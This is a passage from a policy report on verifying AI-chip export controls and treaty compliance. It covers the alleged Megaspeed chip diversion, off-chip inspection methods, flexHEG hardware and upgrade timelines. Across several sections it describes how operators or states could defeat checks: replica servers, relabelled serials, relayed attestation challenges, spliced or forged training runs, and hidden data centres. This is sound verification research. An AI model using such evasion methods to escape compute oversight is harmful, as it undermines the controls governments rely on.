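Accounts also conflict about what Huang knew of the June 2025 block. He told the House committees that he had learned of it "quite a bit later". Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified that he had told Huang "right away" and that Huang had accepted it, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia general counsel says he told Jensen Huang 'right away'* (2026). *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that, according to the committee's Republicans, Huang could not recall, or did not know, on 1 December why Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed or what checks it had made on the company. On 3 December he cited the resistance to inspections as the reason. He may have asked his staff in the meantime. Even so, an oversight body could not safely have relied on Huang's word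 in October without seeing the inspection records.

### What a count, a serial number and a signed reply are worth

These cases make it possible to compare five kinds of evidence against an adversary who allegedly prepared for inspections.

| Evidence | What it can establish | How an operator could defeat it | Honest reason for a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head count | Enough objects of the right shape are present | Replicas or borrowed machines | Stock is at another site |
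| Serial number on a label | The label matches the sales record | Moving or copying the label | A repair shop swapped a part |
| Working chip that signs a challenge | A genuine, identified chip is present now | Extracting the key, or relaying the challenge to a chip elsewhere | The machine has failed, or the site lacks power or cooling |
| Power use | Something is consuming about as much electricity as the declared chips would | Running other equipment | The chips are in storage or idle |
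| Shipping records | Goods of a stated kind moved between stated places | False descriptions or unmarked boxes | A clerk made an error, or the resale was lawful |

The head count is the weakest test because a smuggler who has prepared replicas will pass almost as often as an honest company. Suppose, with invented figures, that 95 of 100 honest warehouses pass a count and 80 of 100 smugglers' warehouses do too. An inspector who initially saw a 5% chance of smuggling would still see a chance of about 4% after a warehouse passed. If only 5 of the 100 smugglers could pass a test in which chips sign a challenge, a pass would lower the inspector's estimate from 5% to about 0.3%.

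Counting servers mainly catches careless operators, so a failed count is more useful than a passed one. An operator who knows about an inspection in advance and still comes up hundreds of servers short has lost them, moved them or kept very poor records, and all three need an explanation.

Serial number labels provide limited assurance. An inspector can check them against the manufacturer's list, which exposes unlabelled substitutes, and can spot duplicates if two sites show the same number. But the alleged relabelling before the December 2025 check was meant to deceive an inspector who would read the stickers. Reading the number electronically from a running chip is better, and having the chip sign a fresh random challenge is better still, because a replica has no key to sign with.

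To run that test in a warehouse, the inspector would choose the boxes and have technicians start the servers with no outside network connection, so that a chip in another country could not respond in their place. As with the random requests for silent chips, a sample of about 20 would probably be enough to catch at least one replica, even if only a tenth of the servers were replicas. In the warehouses that prosecutors describe, the real servers had already gone, so the first box tested might have exposed the scheme.

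An honest operator could not always comply immediately, because some of Nvidia's largest systems need liquid cooling and can't run in an ordinary warehouse. The inspector could then have a few units taken under seal to a working data centre, or at least open them and look at the components. These are modest requests for equipment worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a unit, and an operator who refused all of them would be behaving much as Megaspeed allegedly did in June 2025.

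Power use is a good way to check a company's claim that its chips are running. An AI chip and its share of the server typically draw at least a kilowatt when busy, so 136,000 of them would need at least 136 megawatts. Electricity suppliers and data-centre landlords keep their own records of consumption, which would be much harder for an operator to falsify than a lease. Low consumption would not prove diversion, because the chips could be sitting unused in boxes, but the company would then have to show that they were there.

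Unlike a signed reply, shipping records can help prove that somebody moved chips, particularly when customs entries, bank transfers and messages between the parties agree, but they can't prove that nobody did. C4ADS found 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. It could identify them because the records named the chips. A search of the same records would probably have missed a server shipped under a false description.

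The most convincing way to disprove diversion by Megaspeed would start with a complete list of the chips it had acquired, including those bought from other sellers, with serial numbers. Independent inspectors would test a random sample at every site, compare power bills with the number of chips supposedly running, and trace any chip that Megaspeed said it had resold or scrapped. They would have to visit all the sites at about the same time so that nobody could move machines between them. An inspection today would show only where the chips are now, so it would miss any that went to China in 2025 and came back before the inspection, though moving chips there and back at this scale would be expensive.

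A single chip from Megaspeed's list, found in China without a licence, would be enough to prove diversion, and payment and transport records could show who had arranged it. Several hundred missing chips would be strong evidence that something was wrong, but would not show where the chips went or rule out theft by an employee. Prosecutors also have to prove that a particular person acted wilfully, and the alleged text messages may be more useful for that than any data from a chip.

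### How many chips reach China

Nobody has a reliable count of smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smuggling is hard to observe directly.

Public records give much smaller numbers. The 50 shipments C4ADS identified took place between 2023 and 2025 and were worth about $13.4 million, enough to buy roughly 400 chips at Megaspeed's average price. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Kondi writes that these findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, because analysts counted only chips that the documents named explicitly. The findings are therefore best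 read as proof that the routes exist, not as an estimate of volume.

Criminal cases suggest a far larger trade. At $34,000 per chip, the $510 million in servers that allegedly went to China in the spring of 2025 would contain about 15,000 chips, and all of Company-1's purchases about 74,000. Both numbers may be too high, since servers with the newest chips cost more. Extrapolating an annual rate from those few weeks would be misleading, because they account for a fifth of what Company-1 bought in two years and so were evidently a burst. Adding Company-1's purchases to Megaspeed's imports could also overstate the trade, because some servers might appear in both totals and nobody has shown that all of either went to China.

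The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling investigators never find. Feldgoise guesses that the undetected share could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. For every 15,000 diverted chips that investigators know about, the true number would then be between 30,000 and 150,000.

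## Treaty proposals for data centres whose chips lack built-in controls

A US export licence mainly restricts where a chip goes and who uses it. A treaty on AI might also restrict what a government does with chips it lawfully owns, for example by banning training runs above a certain size. Suppose a signatory tells inspectors that none of the 10,000 chips in one of its data centres has built-in controls they can rely on. The chips may be too old to have such controls, or they may have security features but come from a factory the inspectors do not trust.

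Several research groups have proposed evidence that an inspectorate could accept from a state whose chips lack built-in controls. Most of their proposals use off-chip verification, which relies on sources outside the chip, such as network taps, power sensors, cameras or inspectors. Baker and colleagues describe a detailed version with six layers, five of which need no special feature in the AI chip.

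| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip signs records of its own work | Researchers have often broken such features, and states might have to replace flawed chips |
| Network taps | Devices copy samples of the data passing between machines | The most revealing taps need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Meters show how hard the chips are working, and trusted machines repeat samples of the work | The estimates have wide margins of error |
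| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations through a protected channel | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Governments gather evidence with their own spies and surveillance | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Whichever layers it uses, the inspectorate has to confirm four things:

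- The declared data centres did the work that the state says they did.
- That work obeys the rules.
- The declared data centres did no other large-scale work.
- The state has no large undeclared data centres or scattered collections of chips.

A state that wants to cheat will choose the kind of violation inspectors are least likely to detect. If inspectors would catch 95% of violations of the first three kinds but only 20% of secret data centres, the state would build one. "Large-scale" here means thousands of chips running for several months, so 300 unexplained chips would matter only if the state could combine them with many others.

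### What outside equipment can see

A network tap copies data as it passes between machines. The most informative place for one is between chips, where a terabyte (a thousand gigabytes) or more can pass every second. But chipmakers keep some of these connections proprietary and seal others into the same package as the chip, so tapping them would mean redesigning some of the data centre's most advanced hardware. Links between servers are easier to tap, though the data there is less informative. They carry roughly 100 gigabytes a second, which would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so the tap could keep only small random samples. Nobody has yet worked out how to tell from such samples whether the machines ran only the declared program.

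Power sensors are simpler. An electricity meter on each server shows when its chips are running, while cameras and seals help show that nobody has bypassed the meter. However, a running chip may use anywhere from less than 1% to about 90% of its capacity, depending on the work and how well-written the program is. Inspectors therefore have to compare the readings with what the declared work should have needed.

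Inspectors can check the declared work itself by rerunning samples of it on a trusted cluster, a small group of machines that both sides help to secure. The inspectorate supplies and runs the machines, while the state controls the room around them and everything that leaves it. This lets the state load a secret program into the cluster, since perhaps only a "pass" or "fail" result will leave the room.

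### Checking one declared training run

Suppose a treaty requires approval for any training run above 10²⁴ operations, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. The state has approval for one run of 10²⁵ operations and says the run used all 10,000 chips for 30 days. These figures are invented, but the steps follow Baker and colleagues.

1. Before training begins, random numbers that the state cannot control fix the model's starting values and the order of its training data. This makes it much harder to prepare a convincing fake in advance.
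2. During training, the state saves a copy of the model at regular intervals, which divides the run into 1,000 segments. Meters record the chips' power use.
3. Afterwards, inspectors pick 60 segments at random. For each one, the trusted cluster loads the model saved at the start, repeats the training and compares the result with the next saved model.
4. Inspectors look for forgeries that a repeated sample would miss.
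5. They compare the computing that the run needed with the computing that the chips could have done.

If the state had invented 50 of the 1,000 segments, a random sample of 60 would have about a 96% chance of including at least one. Repeating those 60 segments takes 6% of the original computing, so a trusted cluster of 1,000 similar chips would need about 18 days.

Even an honestly reported run will seldom give exactly the same results when repeated. Computers round long numbers, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, if a machine keeps only three significant figures and adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two fours first and then adds the result to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. Chips that share a calculation may add in a different order each time. Inspectors could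 measure how large these differences normally are and investigate only larger ones. In some training experiments that Baker and colleagues cite, the random differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

When inspectors check a finished model's answers instead of its training, an exact match looks achievable. Both sides would have to use the same random settings, the same batches of requests and whole-number arithmetic, which largely avoids the rounding problem.

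Sampling would miss some forgeries. A state could join the first half of one genuine run to the second half of another. Only the segment at the join would be false, and a sample of 60 would have a 6% chance of including it. But the model's values would probably jump there, and inspectors can check all 1,000 segments for jumps with little computation. A state could also submit a program that appears to train a model but only copies in values computed beforehand, so inspectors would need to examine the code as well.

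A state could also account for the chip time used in a secret run by declaring the same work twice. Inspectors could search for identical or nearly identical declarations and allow very few of them, since an honest operator would normally save a result and reuse it. Researchers have tested only some of these defences, and a state might find a forgery that nobody has thought of.

The last step is to account for the chips' time. The simplest of the three methods that Baker and colleagues describe assumes that the state ran its program efficiently:

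chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per chip-hour × best realistic utilisation)

If a chip can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second, its peak is 3.6 × 10¹⁸ an hour. Well-run training commonly achieves about half the peak, so the declared run accounts for about 5.6 million chip-hours. The 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, which leaves 1.6 million, or 23%, unaccounted for. That would be enough for a secret run of about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, three times the size that needs approval.

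An honest state whose program reached only 40% of the peak would leave the same gap, so inspectors cannot use this calculation to distinguish poor engineering from cheating. They could narrow the gap by using figures from similar data centres, or by helping the state's engineers make the program more efficient. They could also check whether the pattern of power use over the month fits the declared run.

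Repeated operations also complicate the accounting, because chips often recalculate intermediate results during training when storing them would take too much memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a declared run of 10²⁵ operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The formula above avoids this problem by counting each useful operation once. If inspectors instead estimate total operations from power readings, they have to agree with the state in advance how much repetition to allow. If the state was allowed 50% for this run but needed none, it could hide 5 × 10²⁴ operations of other work.

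Off-chip accounting therefore suits rules that leave some room for error. An unexplained 3 × 10²⁴ operations would be a serious problem under a limit of 10²⁴, but a minor one under a limit of 10²⁶.

### Restricting what the chips can do

Scher and Thiergart wrote their report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that powerful AI built under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. They are therefore interested in ruling out large training runs altogether, and some of their methods do not require inspectors to learn what the chips are computing.

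The most promising proposal is to limit the connections between groups of chips. Inspectors would divide the data centre into pods of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. Training one model across many pods requires them to keep exchanging updates to the model's values. For a model with 70 billion values, at two bytes each, one full set of updates is 140 gigabytes. A pod that only answers users' questions in text sends out a few kilobytes at a time. A limit between those levels would let the state keep running finished models while making a large training run impractically slow.

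The limit would work on older chips because it needs only ordinary networking equipment, with inspections and cameras to make sure nobody adds a cable. However, it could block legitimate services that produce images or video, and researchers keep finding ways to train models with less communication.

Inspectors could also watch an approved program run once, with temporary access to its code, and record the chips' power use and network traffic. Afterwards they would check only that new readings matched the recorded ones. Scher and Thiergart think that without this baseline, a state could disguise training as ordinary use by running it perhaps 20% more slowly.

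They rated each method's feasibility and estimated how long it would take to prepare, as of November 2024.

| Method | Feasibility | Time to prepare | What the state must allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting and identifying chips | High | Under 1 year | Inspectors in the building |
| Switching chips off | High | Under 1 year | Loss of their use |
| Limits on connections | High | Under 1 year | Changes to the network, with continuing checks |
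| Comparing power use with an approved baseline | High | Under 2 years | Temporary access to code |
| Repeating samples of declared work | Medium | 1 to 5 years | Secret programs and data inside a trusted cluster |

The methods that are ready soonest tend to require more physical access or restrict the chips more. A state that says its hardware is not ready can therefore still offer inspectors more access or accept tighter restrictions on its chips. MIRI's *Summary*, published in March 2026, cautions against relying on the new chips that companies sell for running trained models, because a determined state might still be able to train models on them.

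### Sealed records and a neutral data centre

*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes putting the verification hardware in the network. Simple devices would produce cryptographic commitments to the data passing through them. A commitment is a short string calculated from a piece of data that does not reveal the data but lets its owner prove later that the data is unchanged.

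The state would then take the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and secured together. Machines there would confirm that the data matched the commitments, run the inspectors' tests on it and release only the results. This resembles the trusted cluster, but the commitments would cover all the network traffic rather than a sample, making it harder for the state to change its account later.

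These devices do not need to be fast or advanced, so the two sides could manufacture them together in an older factory and examine them closely. Nobody can fully inspect a finished cutting-edge AI chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues estimate that narrow-purpose devices like these might take as little as several months to design, build and install. They also judge that inspectors cannot yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing but could after about five years of serious effort. The two estimates are compatible because the devices are only one part of a system that also needs a neutral data centre, tested software and very strong security. But a state could cite the five-year estimate to excuse a delay in installing the devices.

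### Accounting for chips from factory to site

These methods work only on chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement problem into three parts: stopping misuse of monitored chips, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that a state has hidden. They conclude that the search for hidden chips is the first part to fail as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls.

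New chips are easier to track than existing ones. Fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, according to Scher and Thiergart, and only three companies make the high-speed memory they need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory, follow it through testing, packaging and shipping, and confirm its arrival at a declared site. Cameras and checks at the doors would then show if anyone removed it. At every stage, the number of chips produced should equal the total in use, in transit, in storage and destroyed. Inspectors could keep the work manageable by checking random samples.

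Nobody has kept such a register for the millions of chips already in use. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Epoch attributed about 1.1 million to China and the rest to smaller and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

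Knowing who owns chips is not enough to locate them. Megaspeed was known to own a very large number of chips, but outsiders still could not locate all of them. Epoch's separate catalogue of large data centres covers sites with only 15% of the world's leading chips, though it was never meant to include smaller sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that tracking new chips has no clear point at which it fails, because inspectors follow each chip individually. That may be too optimistic for treaties with very low limits. An error of 0.1% in a register of 20.2 million chips would conceal about 20,000 chips, enough for a substantial secret data centre. If a violation needed only 1,000 chips, the register would have to be even more accurate.

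### Signs of a hidden data centre

Large data centres are hard to hide mainly because they produce so much heat. A site with 10,000 Nvidia H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits in a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but it typically needs cooling towers or a large chiller plant. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a small building with a row of cooling towers would look unusual in satellite images.

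Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which ban training runs above a specific size, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The next table combines their descriptions with the time a hidden site would need for a banned training run, assuming that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second.

| Hidden H100s | Time for 10²⁴ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations | What an outsider might see |
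|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 289 days | 792 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 79 years | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 8 years | Unusually large cooling equipment for the building |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 289 days | Cooling and power equipment on a scale that is difficult to conceal |

Under the loosest ban, a violator would need about 79,000 chips to get results within a year, and inspectors would have a good chance of finding them. Under the strictest, 1,000 chips in an ordinary building could finish a banned run in a month. The strictest proposal would also require monitoring to start at 16 H100s, far too few for a satellite to identify.

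There is little published evidence on how well data centres can be detected. In one test, on data centres that nobody had tried to hide, a program that searches satellite images recognised every site above 10 megawatts but missed the smaller ones, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their 10,000-chip figure is based on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may do better. They conclude that even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection if a state concealed them.

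Data centres are harder to identify from electricity records than from cooling equipment. A 10-megawatt load that barely changes between day and night would stand out from offices, but not from smelters, paper mills or cryptocurrency mines. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines. A load of 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s, would be similar to what millions of ordinary businesses each use.

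People may be a better source of information, since a secret data centre needs builders, suppliers, maintenance staff and engineers. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, leaving out Microsoft staff, and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, though a secret project might manage with fewer. They suggest that the state regularly send relevant employees to a building secured by the inspectorate. Every visit would last the same time, so that a whistleblower's visit would not stand out. Hiding a data centre in an unusual way can also create witnesses. For example, few companies have experience of putting data centres underwater, so a state that tried it would probably have to involve one of them.

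Scher and Thiergart recommend focusing on the supply of chips and supplementing this with searches for secret sites. They think searching might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered. But neither method can fully replace the other, since even a perfect register of new chips would not reveal chips that a state hid before the treaty began.

### Cost, secrecy and readiness

An inspectorate might need millions of sensors to cover every AI chip in the world's data centres. Making them would be a large manufacturing job, but Baker and colleagues' figures suggest that replacing the chips could be worse, since 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Using one sensor per server rack instead of one per chip would be cheaper, but the margins of error would be wider.

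Governments may worry more about spying. A network tap handles data that a rival would like to steal, and a dishonest inspectorate could hide a transmitter or a means of sabotage in the tap. Baker and colleagues propose using simple, open designs, letting the inspected state take apart a random sample of the devices, and keeping the rest off the internet. Inspectors would read the logs on site, accompanied by the state's officials. These precautions would reduce the risk but not remove it. One security expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every type of specialised security chip they had obtained.

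Protecting secrets during inspections is especially difficult when a government also uses the chips for military or intelligence work. Harack and colleagues advise states to keep AI data centres away from other sensitive equipment, so that later inspections expose less. An existing data centre may already be near such equipment, which could give a state a genuine reason to refuse inspectors but accept meters where electricity enters the building.

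Stricter limits would also make inspections more intrusive. By Baker and colleagues' figures, 100 high-end gaming cards have as much computing power as 33 H100s, so the 16-chip monitoring threshold equals about 50 gaming cards. If a treaty covered such cards, inspectors would have to check small businesses and hobbyists. Baker and colleagues avoid this by considering only work that needs thousands of AI chips, and accept that some smaller violations will go undetected. Koopmanschap and Barten leave legal, commercial and sovereignty objections out of their assessment, although any of these could stop a scheme before technical problems did.

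Much of the equipment and software does not exist in a tested form, which is the greatest obstacle for now. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to circumvent the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. They found that funders had granted $4.1 million in 2024 for research on tamper-resistant modules built into servers, and they expected another $2 million to $10 million for related work. That is unlikely to pay for the five years of serious effort that Harack and colleagues have in mind. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but nobody knows how well they would work against a disciplined government.

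### How much the reason for a delay still matters

At a declared site, good off-chip checks could make it much less important why the chips lack built-in controls. Suppose the state with 10,000 older chips lets inspectors count them, install cameras and limit the connections between pods. If the limits work, the chips cannot take part in a large training run, whether the state delayed its upgrade because of a factory backlog or because it hoped to cheat. The inspectorate does not have to determine which while the upgrade continues.

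As a last resort, Koopmanschap and Barten rely on switching off any chips that inspectors cannot verify by other methods, with inspectors confirming that the chips stay off. At $2 per chip-hour, a rental price that Baker and colleagues use, switching off 300 chips would cost the state about $430,000 a month, and switching off all 10,000 would cost about $14 million. An honest state could probably bear the smaller cost while it finished repairs, but the larger one would be a heavy penalty for a delay that might not be its fault.

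But the substitutes have to be in place quickly. On the figures used above, 10,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in 29 days. A state that took six months to install power meters would have time for six such runs, and it could blame the delay on the same shortages and technical problems that held up the original hardware. An inspectorate could avoid much of this risk by requiring crude measures from the first day, such as counting, cameras, limits on connections or a shutdown, and it could relax them as better equipment arrived.

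A state with military secrets in a data centre could still turn the chips off or move them to another site, so secrecy alone would not justify refusing every measure. Cooperation is harder to interpret than refusal, because a state with a secret data centre would have a strong reason to cooperate at its declared one.

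## Hardware upgrades: what they involve and how long they take

Some hardware upgrades take a few minutes per server, and others could take most of a decade. An operator who says a control is missing because the upgrade is slow may well be right. To judge that claim, an oversight body has to know what the upgrade involves and how long it should take. The most detailed published design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (flexHEG), which nobody has yet built in full.

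### How a flexHEG would enforce a limit on training

In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the engineering companion to their study of treaties, Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe hardware with two main parts. A small computer called a guarantee processor would monitor the AI chip, ideally placed so that all data entering or leaving the chip must pass through it. A sealed enclosure would protect the chip and the processor from tampering. The processor's design would be public, so rival governments could compare it with scans of randomly chosen units.

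To enforce a limit on training, the processors would keep a shared count of operations.

1. The operator switches every chip off and on again to clear its memory, and each processor starts its count at zero.
2. Each processor counts the operations that its own chip performs.
3. When a chip sends data to another chip, its processor attaches a log listing every chip that could have influenced the data and how much work each had done.
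4. The receiving processor merges this log with its own, keeping the higher figure for each chip.
5. If the next step would take the total over the limit, the processor blocks it.

The log needs a separate entry for each chip to avoid counting work twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its own 2,000 again, giving 5,000. Separate entries give the correct total of 3,000. Even for a million chips, the log would take up only about 30 megabytes.

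An operator could try to reset the count by stopping just below the limit, saving the half-trained model and loading it again as if it were new training data. Petrie and Aarne suggest having an auditor vouch for large amounts of incoming data, or holding the data outside the system for about three months. With that delay and a limit of 10²⁶ operations, an operator would need more than two years to reach 10²⁷ this way.

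The rules could change after installation. Each chip would need a new licence every few months, and the licence would specify the oldest version of the rules the chip could run. An update would be valid only if enough of the agreed parties had signed it, say five governments out of seven. An operator could put off an update for a few months at most before losing the use of the chip. But if the governments could not agree on an update, an honest operator might have to wait for it.

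### When someone opens the enclosure

If inspectors only need to check past work, the enclosure just has to show whether someone has opened it. A chip that enforces a limit by itself needs more protection, because an owner who no longer cared about getting caught could break in and remove the control. Sensors in the enclosure, such as a fine wire mesh, would detect the intrusion, and a battery would keep them running during power cuts.

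The device would then erase its secret keys, so it could no longer sign reports. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing thousands of microscopic fuses, which the manufacturer would have to design into the chip. A capacitor that sends a damaging voltage through the chip would be easier to add later.

A false alarm would also leave an honest operator with a dead chip and no way to prove its identity electronically. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even a low rate of false alarms could disrupt a large cluster. If one chip in 1,000 had a false alarm each year, an operator with 10,000 chips would lose about ten a year. Losing 300 in a month would need another explanation, such as a faulty batch of sensors. Inspectors could check for tampering by looking for cuts and drill marks if the operator had kept the dead chips.

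An enclosure around a whole server rack would be quicker to develop than one for each chip, but the more chips it held, the more often technicians would need to open it for repairs. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare chips so that the rack could keep working after a few failures.

### Four kinds of upgrade

| Upgrade | Who has to act | Published time estimate | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
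| New firmware | The component's maker writes and signs it; the operator installs it | 2 to 4 years for a flexHEG, if integration is easy | Relies on security features already in the hardware |
| Added module | A module maker and the operator, often with the chip designer's help | 2 to 4 years, if integration is easy | Easier to disconnect or deceive |
| Replacement server with an existing newer chip | The server maker and the operator | None; depends on orders and deliveries | Expensive |
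| Redesigned chip | The chip designer and its factory | 1 to 4 years to change the leading designs | Does nothing for older chips |

Chips with secure boot run only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, so operators can't run their own. Operators already receive ordinary security patches, but these are far simpler than firmware that would turn an existing component into a guarantee processor. Firmware is also vulnerable to physical attack. An attacker can sometimes get a chip to accept forged firmware by disturbing the voltage while the chip checks the signature.

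Petrie and Aarne think the network card is the most promising place to add a module, because data travelling between servers passes through it. Amazon already fits its own network cards in Nvidia's large rack systems, so a different company's card can work there. But large cloud companies have built their own network management and encryption around their existing cards, and replacing those cards would be costly.

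Replacing servers could help an operator whose chips lack a feature that newer models have. For example, Nvidia's monitoring software can attest Blackwell chips but not H100s. At $34,000 per chip, the average price implied by Megaspeed's imports, replacing 10,000 chips would cost $340 million. If the operator sold the old machines, the buyer would have 10,000 chips that lack the feature.

### Time and cost at each stage

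The published estimates cover design much better than the later stages.

| Stage | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Design | Enclosure: 2 to 10 person-years. Processor: 12 to 44. Recording the chips' work: about 24. Automatic rule checks: 14 or more |
| Security testing | No separate figure; reaching a high standard of physical security could take several years |
| Manufacture | 1 to 4 years for a redesigned chip, including design work |
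| Installation | No figure for a retrofit; 2.7 to 3.9 years for new chips to displace old ones in frontier AI development |
| Acceptance by both sides | No figure |

The design estimates total roughly 50 to 90 person-years. A team of 30 could do that much work in two or three years, although some parts depend on others and would have to wait. Petrie and Aarne describe a programme costing $10 million to $100 million. Even the lower figure is more than twice the $4.1 million that funders granted in 2024 for research on tamper-resistant server modules.

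For redesigned chips, Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years by adding the time to design the chips and the time for them to displace older ones. Ansari cites an earlier estimate of 18 months to four years for development plus four years for deployment, or 5.5 to 8 years in total. Both estimates are rough, partly because Nvidia does not publish its design schedules. Petrie and Aarne start counting when the manufacturer begins work, so a government that passed a law before then could wait longer.

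The cost per chip is even less certain. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would tolerate a 1–2% increase in cost in normal circumstances, 5% if regulations required it, and 20% with strong support from their leaders. On a $340 million purchase, 5% would be $17 million. These percentages are design targets, and no supplier has offered a flexHEG at such a price. Encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fastest links would also reduce performance, because it would require computing equal to about 3% of the chip's capacity.

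Installation could be fairly quick. If 10,000 chips sit in 1,250 servers and a technician needs half an hour to fit a module in each server, four technicians could finish in about 20 working days. Testing the modules and scheduling the work around customers might take several times as long.

Acceptance would be simpler for a domestic regulator, which could publish a standard and test devices against it. Two rival states would each want to examine the design, watch the factory and take apart random samples. Either state could stall by repeatedly asking for more tests. An inspectorate should therefore record when each state received the devices and what it objected to, so that it doesn't blame an operator for a delay that the other state caused.

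### What is ready now

Ansari's 2026 review rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. Some appear at more than one level because a simple version is more developed than a secure one.

| Rating | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or product exists | Inspections, cloud billing records, site-level power monitoring |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Software location checks, chip registries, attestation using existing commercial features |
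| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | FlexHEGs, secure counting of operations on the chip, hardware off-switches |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Training runs that need several parties' cryptographic approval |

The ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work, and secret projects may be further ahead. The ratings can also become outdated quickly. In April 2026 Ansari rated software location checks as near-term, but by the end of November Nvidia's software for estimating which country a chip is in covered more than 100,000 chips. That software doesn't meet the standard a treaty would need, but an operator could no longer cite the April rating to argue that no location software existed.

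FlexHEGs have made less progress. In 2024, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues hoped in *Interim Report* that manufacturers could produce them at scale within two to four years. They also described a demonstration device that would cost under $5,000, mostly for the AI processor. By 2025 there was a prototype that measured power use, but in April 2026 Ansari wrote that nobody had fabricated the full design or tested it against physical attacks.

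Some of the parts already exist in other products. Intel sells licences that unlock features on its processors, and two companies sell small cryptographic devices whose enclosures have the highest US government security rating. AI chips are much harder to enclose because a single one can give off 1,200 watts of heat. O'Gara and colleagues note that much of the research on tamper protection concerns low-power devices such as smart cards, and that adapting it may take a lot of work. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures.

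Operators can currently get inspections, meters, seals and some attestation, but not a tested flexHEG. No operator could have bought one, so not having one isn't evidence of whether an operator is honest.

### Checking the excuse

If an operator says that no upgrade is available, the oversight body can check this against the supplier's release date and other operators' experience, as it can with a late security patch. If even one operator with the same equipment has a working upgrade, then an upgrade exists. Others might still be unable to get it, since suppliers may serve their largest customers first and export controls may prevent them from selling to some countries. The supplier should be able to confirm either explanation.

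When an operator says it could not install an available upgrade, the evidence has to come from its own orders, delivery dates, work records and spending. Suppose a module goes on sale in March with a 12-week delivery time, and the rule takes effect on 1 September. Two operators miss the deadline and both blame the supplier. One ordered in March, paid a deposit and has letters from the supplier postponing delivery until October. The other ordered in the last week of August, when it could not have expected delivery before mid-November. An inspector could distinguish them using the supplier's order book and the bank's payment records, which would be harder to falsify than the operators' own accounts.

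Work records become more useful once the modules arrive. They should show which servers technicians upgraded each day and why they skipped others. A shortage of technicians would be a poor explanation if the same operator had installed 5,000 new chips that month. Inspectors should also check which machines the operator has left until last. If 300 chips miss every round of installation and are all supposedly in a hall that no inspector has entered, inspectors should visit that hall next.

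Orders and invoices are more useful for identifying an operator who never tried to comply than for showing that an operator is honest. An operator hiding a valuable secret project might order every module on time and spend $17 million on them as cover.

### How quickly older chips lose importance

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that rules need not cover every existing chip to be effective. If all new chips have controls, chips without them will make up a shrinking share of the world's computing power. This has happened to earlier generations of chips. Epoch AI's data show that Nvidia's Ampere generation fell from 87% of the computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips at the end of 2022 to 21% two years later. The total computing power of installed Ampere chips rose slightly, but their share fell because Nvidia sold so many of the newer Hopper chips.

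Growth is still fast. Epoch AI reported in autumn 2026 that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which means it doubled every nine months. If total capacity grows by a factor of *g* each year, all new chips have controls, and no older chips retire, the older chips' share after *t* years is

1 ÷ *g*ᵗ.

| Years after all new chips have controls | Older chips' share if capacity grows 2.5 times a year | Share if it grows 1.5 times a year |
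|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 67% |
| 2 | 16% | 44% |
| 3 | 6% | 30% |
| 4 | 3% | 20% |

With the same growth of 2.5 times a year, delaying the requirement by one year would leave 2.5 times as much computing power without controls. O'Gara and colleagues therefore consider retrofits especially valuable and redesigned chips less promising.

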